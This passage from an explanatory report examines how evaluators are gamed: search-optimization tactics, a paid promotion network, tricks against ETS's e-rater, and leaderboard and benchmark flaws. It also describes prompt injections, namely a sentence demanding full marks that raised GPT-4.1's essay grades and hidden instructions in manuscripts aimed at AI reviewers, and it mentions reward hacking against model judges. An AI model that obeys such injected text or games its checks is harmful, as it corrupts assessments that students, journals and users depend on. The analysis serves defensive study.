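Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on that in *Beyond the Vacuum*. They ran 1,000 test queries with five pages each and optimized zero to four of the target page's competitors. They also trained a small model to read all five pages and choose a combination of tactics for the target. The table shows the target's share of the answer and a language model's rating of faithfulness.

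| What the target page does | Share if no competitor optimizes | Average share across all levels of competition | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 18.0% | 8.3 |
| Adds quotations | 22.0% | 19.6% | 5.1 |
| Becomes more concise | 23.4% | 21.1% | 8.0 |
| Uses AutoGEO, an automated rewriter | 27.2% | 24.8% | 6.6 |
| Uses the trained model | 32.6% | 29.9% | 4.9 |

When four of the five pages were optimized, a target that used any single tactic got a smaller share than it would have had if nobody had optimized. For most tactics, a target that did nothing got an even smaller share on average, so publishers can feel forced to optimize even though it doesn't benefit them as a group.

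The trained model's advantage fell much less, by only 11% between no competition and the highest level of competition, but the competitors used other methods. Sourirajan and colleagues didn't test what happens when all five pages use the trained model. The average gain would again be zero, because five pages that split an answer always have an average share of 20%.

The last column is more worrying for readers, because the tactic that won the largest share also had the lowest faithfulness. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that the score measures how far the content departs from the original page, so true additions lower it too. They also told the rewriting model not to invent quotations or numbers. That is a reasonable defense, but it doesn't show how many of the additions were true. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), which introduced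 AutoGEO, reports that its rewrites don't make the assistant's answers less useful. AutoGEO also lost faithfulness in this test, though that is a different measure from usefulness.

A gain can also disappear without any new competition. In one audit that Martinez mentions, 18% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews were still cited two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Martinez reviewed 45 studies, and none showed a lasting effect across several assistants on whether they find a page in the first place.

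### A paid network that changed its format

GEO is already a business. To study one operation, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, paid a Chinese vendor to publish two articles about a company that didn't exist. Starting from the accounts that published the articles, they searched for others that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They analyzed 1,985 accounts on three platforms, with about 466,000 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

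These accounts hadn't earned a reputation. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had nine followers, and 68% of the core accounts there had published a promotion as their first article. The accounts wrote for machines, and as Chinese assistants began to search the web, articles that rank or recommend products grew from 16% of the network's promotions on Bilibili in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

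In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for recommendations in categories where the network had clients. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. Counting copies on other sites raises this to 7%, and counting every page that named the client raises it to 20%, though some of those pages were surely genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant cited the highest share of pages written by the network's accounts, 18%, largely because it drew on Baidu's own publishing platform.

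In a larger set of questions, the assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%. Some clients would have been named anyway, and those that published more weren't named more often, so these figures don't show that the articles worked. In a smaller test, the assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited at least one page naming it, and in 15% of the other answers. This gap could mean that the articles had an effect, or that well-known brands get both more coverage and more recommendations.

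The network responded to exposure by changing its titles. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product, with ranked lists as the evidence. Articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% of the network's promotions on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of active accounts didn't fall.

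One client, a bicycle brand, kept using ranking articles through the summer. In the first days of September 2026, 71 of its 80 new articles were not rankings. Many warned readers that rankings and AI answers are misleading, then explained where the brand "really" stood. A Chinese regulator had issued a bulletin against GEO marketing that month, but Tang and colleagues can't show that it caused the switch. Most of the accounts that published the new articles had published the old rankings in August.

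## Field data: essay scoring, peer review and AI leaderboards

Tang and colleagues had to track down an uncooperative promotion network. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for admission to US graduate schools, had an easier way to study gaming. It asked people to try to fool its essay-scoring software, e-rater, years before using it on the GRE.

E-rater scores an essay with a weighted sum of features such as grammatical errors, word length and rarity, and paragraph length. ETS sets the weights so that the scores match those human readers gave past essays as closely as possible. This works on ordinary essays because people who write well also tend to know more words and write more in the time allowed. But someone who wants a high score can use long, rare words and write more without writing well.

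### Writers who tried to fool e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited 27 writers, including students, linguistics professors and ETS test specialists. The researchers told the writers how e-rater worked, including particular words it looked for. For each exam question, a writer had to produce one essay that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer intended, also scored the essays on the GRE's 1-to-6 scale.

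*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that the writers produced 63 essays and made a prediction for 54 of them.

| Gap between e-rater's score and the readers' average | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more, as intended | 3 | 0 |
| 2 points to just under 3, as intended | 5 | 3 |
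| 1 or 1.5 points, as intended | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point, as intended | 6 | 4 |
| None, or in the other direction | 4 | 14 |

Repeating whole paragraphs, either word for word or with a few changes, raised scores most effectively. Other writers put faulty logic or rambling into complex sentences full of relevant vocabulary. Lowering a score was harder. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), some underrated essays had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

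The table may overstate the writers' skill a little. E-rater may have tended to score this whole set of essays too high, since it also did not underrate 14 of the 24 that were meant to score too low. Still, eight essays gained at least two points on a six-point scale, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to score high.

Ordinary validation had missed how far e-rater's scores could diverge from human readers' when writers tried to fool it. In a companion study with about 1,700 prospective graduate students, who were not trying to fool it, e-rater's score was within one point of a human reader's 93% of the time. On the trick essays, that rate fell to 65%. Agreement between the two human readers fell much less, from 99% to 92%.

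### Filters and a human check

ETS added filters that flag repetitive or off-topic essays and send them to human readers. It began using e-rater on GRE essays in 2008.

ETS also limited e-rater's effect on scores. In the arrangement Wendler and Bridgeman describe, one person reads every essay, and e-rater's score serves only as a check. The human score stands unless the two disagree, in which case a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the human scores. A candidate who fools e-rater therefore gains at most a second reading.

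ETS had a practical reason for this caution. E-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did, but essays from Taiwan showed no such gap. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes ETS researchers who suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because they have students memorize long passages. A reader may notice that a memorized passage hardly fits the question, while e-rater detects only its good grammar and structure. Later ETS research pointed to e-rater's light penalties for language errors and its higher scores for long essays, so coaching may explain only part of the gap.

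ETS may not have kept the arrangement. Perelman also quotes a 2020 ETS web page that describes the final score as the average of the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree. If a 3 from the reader and a 4 from e-rater count as close, the candidate gets 3.5, so fooling the software adds half a point.

### Essays that mean nothing

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, wanted to show that e-rater ignores meaning. In 2014 he and three undergraduates spent four weeks building the BABEL Generator, which turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Perelman then submitted its essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, often joining the paragraphs of two essays to make a longer one.

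All 38 essays in his results scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 of them scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long. His web page, *BABEL Generator*, mentions another essay that received a zero and a warning that it was too long, so one of ETS's existing filters did catch that essay.

ETS responded with a filter specifically for nonsense essays written by BABEL. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The researchers then used e-rater's own measurements to train a classifier to tell these essays from real ones, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays.

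The measurements that BABEL exploited to fool e-rater could also expose its essays. E-rater's score is a weighted sum, so rarer words keep raising it. The classifier can instead learn that no real candidate uses words as rare as BABEL's. BABEL's essays and the real candidates' essays didn't overlap in word rarity.

The filter also did little harm to honest candidates. It flagged 90 of 434,656 real exam essays, and human readers had given 89 of those either the lowest score or no valid score. (The figure of 90 adds the study's counts for each task. The abstract gives 76, which covers only one task.)

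Perelman calls the filter "a solution in search of a problem", since nobody can run his BABEL generator in an exam room. He expects candidates can still raise their scores by padding their essays and memorizing long, rare words. The filter does not change the scoring formula. The 2016 version of e-rater, which had a few new features, still gave nearly all the BABEL essays a 5 on one English proficiency task.

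There is some evidence that milder tricks raise scores less. Cahill and colleagues cite an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and the experiment didn't combine the new words with padding. His objection seems right about the filter, which none of these studies tested against a writer trying to get past it. How much a coached candidate could gain is less certain.

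### Language models as graders

A language model that scores essays can follow an argument, so nonsense should be less likely to get a high score. But the model can also act on instructions that a writer puts in the essay.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested several models on Estonian trial exams. The models graded nine aspects of each essay separately, from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27 points. For most models, more than half of the total scores for ninth-grade essays fell within the range of the two human graders' scores.

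Karjus and colleagues then took 100 ninth-grade essays and added to each a sentence telling the grader to give the maximum score. GPT-4.1 raised its scores by 6.43 points on average. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The researchers describe most of the gains as small, but GPT-4.1 normally gave ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points, so if these 100 were typical, the average gain was about 70% of the points still available.

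The grading prompt had no protection against this, and a human reader would probably notice the sentence. Separating the submission from the instructions, which worked well in Roy and colleagues' résumé tests, should help here too. Filtering by wording looks less promising. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) tests five types of injected text, which target the grading rubric, the reference answer, the question, the grade itself or the grader's role. A filter that searches for demands for full marks could miss a claim that the answer key has changed.

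GPT-4.1 also graded its own writing very generously. Karjus and colleagues had it write 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam, with the rubric as guidance, and then grade them. It gave 19 of them full marks and the other one 26. It gave real students an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them about 14. Karjus and colleagues treat the high scores mainly as a sign of how well models can write to a rubric. The scores could equally reflect the self-preference that Xu and colleagues found in résumé screening, and without human scores for the 20 essays, we can't tell which.

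Older tricks still work on some graders. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested a grader that was almost perfect on real answers. It accepted 6%, 19% and 44% of the fake answers from three gaming strategies. The most successful strategy was to list as many plausible answers as possible, which suits a candidate who knows the topic but not the answer. The paper's remedy is to add such answers to the grader's training data. Like the BABEL filter, this covers only tricks that somebody has already thought of.

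### Instructions hidden in research papers

Some human peer reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot and ask for a review, which can expose the review to prompt injection.

In July 2025 the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) examined 18 such manuscripts. The hidden text ranged from a simple request for a positive review to a detailed evaluation framework.

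The count of 18, tiny for a site of that size, is a poor measure of how common the practice is. Journals and conferences usually keep submissions private, and Lin points out that authors could hide a prompt during review and remove it before publication. The 18 may come only from authors who forgot to remove the prompt or saw no need to.

One defense of the hidden text is that it was a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because the prompts consistently favored the papers' authors. A trap only needs to put a recognizable mark in the review, such as an unusual phrase, and it works just as well if the review is negative. An instruction to praise the paper helps the author whether or not anyone gets caught. Lin allows that motives probably varied, from naive copying to calculated manipulation.

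Publishers had different rules on using AI in peer review. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Under a ban, an instruction hidden in a paper can work only on a reviewer who is breaking the rules, and that reviewer has a reason not to report it.

Authors can also prepare better than job applicants can, because they can upload a draft to the same public chatbots that reviewers use, read the review, and change the hidden text until it works. An applicant seldom knows which screener an employer uses or why it rejected them. *ChatGPT* (2025) describes an attack on AI reviewers that combines hidden text, cues that signal a change of topic, and repeated refinement.

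That makes filters for known wording weak and penalties more important. The penalty needed to deter authors depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, and a hidden instruction would raise this to 35% if nobody noticed. If the only penalty is rejection, the instruction still improves the paper's chances unless checks catch at least 29% of cases. For a weak paper whose chances would rise from 5% to 15%, checks would have to catch two thirds. Rejection therefore does least to deter authors with the worst papers, who had little chance anyway. A ban on future submissions would deter them more, at least if they hope to write better papers later.

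### Entering many models and publishing the best

Companies that build AI models face evaluators too, since a high place on a public leaderboard attracts customers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes one of the best known, Chatbot Arena. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better one. The votes determine each model's score. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

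Hiding the models' names keeps voters from favoring a brand, but it doesn't stop a company from entering several versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

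Some of the benefit of multiple entries comes from luck. Suppose a company enters the same model ten times, and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest score will be about 31 points too high on average, or about 41 with 30 entries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this on the real Arena and found that a company could gain an advantage even with identical entries.

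Luck alone probably doesn't explain the simulated 100 points, because the typical error would have to be about 65 points. The simulated versions presumably also differed in how much voters liked them, so part of the gain is what the leaderboard is meant to reward. A company improves its product by picking the version voters prefer, if they prefer it for good reasons. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Private testing makes this easier, much as Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ sampling finds answers that score well on the proxy.

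Publishing the score of every version a company tested would let readers correct for luck, and new votes on the published version would gradually reduce its effect. Neither would help if the company had found a style that voters like for bad reasons.

### When a test wears out

Many AI benchmarks have right and wrong answers, so a model can't raise its score by flattering voters. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and runs automated tests on the model's fix. Some of its tasks turned out to be impossible, so in August 2024 OpenAI released a repaired version with 500 tasks that people had checked. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this version as more reliable.

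In February 2026, 18 months after SWE-bench Verified was released, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop relying on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's problems and solutions had also appeared in the models' training data.

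Those percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. A model that failed all of these and solved every other task would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. A model could still pass a faulty task by guessing what the test required, or if it had memorized the original fix. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

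SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public code, which models also train on, so a model may have already seen them even if no developer cheated. Keeping a test private could prevent this, but outsiders then couldn't check it for faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified had many faulty tasks even though it was public and people had checked it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI had confirmed that 16% of the old benchmark's tasks were broken, which is a minimum because that audit covered only the tasks that models often failed.

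A replacement benchmark could also grade an AI-written change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it (accept it into the project), instead of by automated tests. A fix that passes the tests but makes the code harder to maintain should then score badly. That would prevent one kind of gaming, but the grade would depend on judgment. If a language model makes that judgment, a policy trained against it could learn to produce whatever the model scores highly, as in the training experiments.

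### Filters, penalties and replacements

A filter is the mildest of these responses. ETS's nonsense detector flagged about one real essay in 4,800, and a flag only meant that a person would read the essay. But each filter covers one type of trick, and ETS could build the filter only after someone had demonstrated the trick.

A rule with penalties can cover tricks that nobody has invented yet, because it can forbid any attempt to influence an AI reviewer. But enforcing it requires catching people and judging their intent. Intent is fairly easy to judge with hidden text, which has few innocent uses in a paper, but much harder with a padded essay. Judging intent makes little sense when a model happened to see a benchmark's answers in training.

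Replacing a test gets rid of its leaks and faults. But scores on the new test can't be compared with years of scores on the old one, and people have had less time to find the new test's faults. Exams avoid some of these problems by constantly changing their questions. That protects against memorized answers, but not against tricks like padding that work on any question.

The most durable protection in these cases was ETS's human check, because it made fooling e-rater useless even if ETS didn't know how it was done. But it also meant paying a person to read every essay, an expense automated scoring was meant to reduce. Peer review already had human readers, and hidden instructions in papers became useful only when some reviewers used chatbots to read the papers for them.
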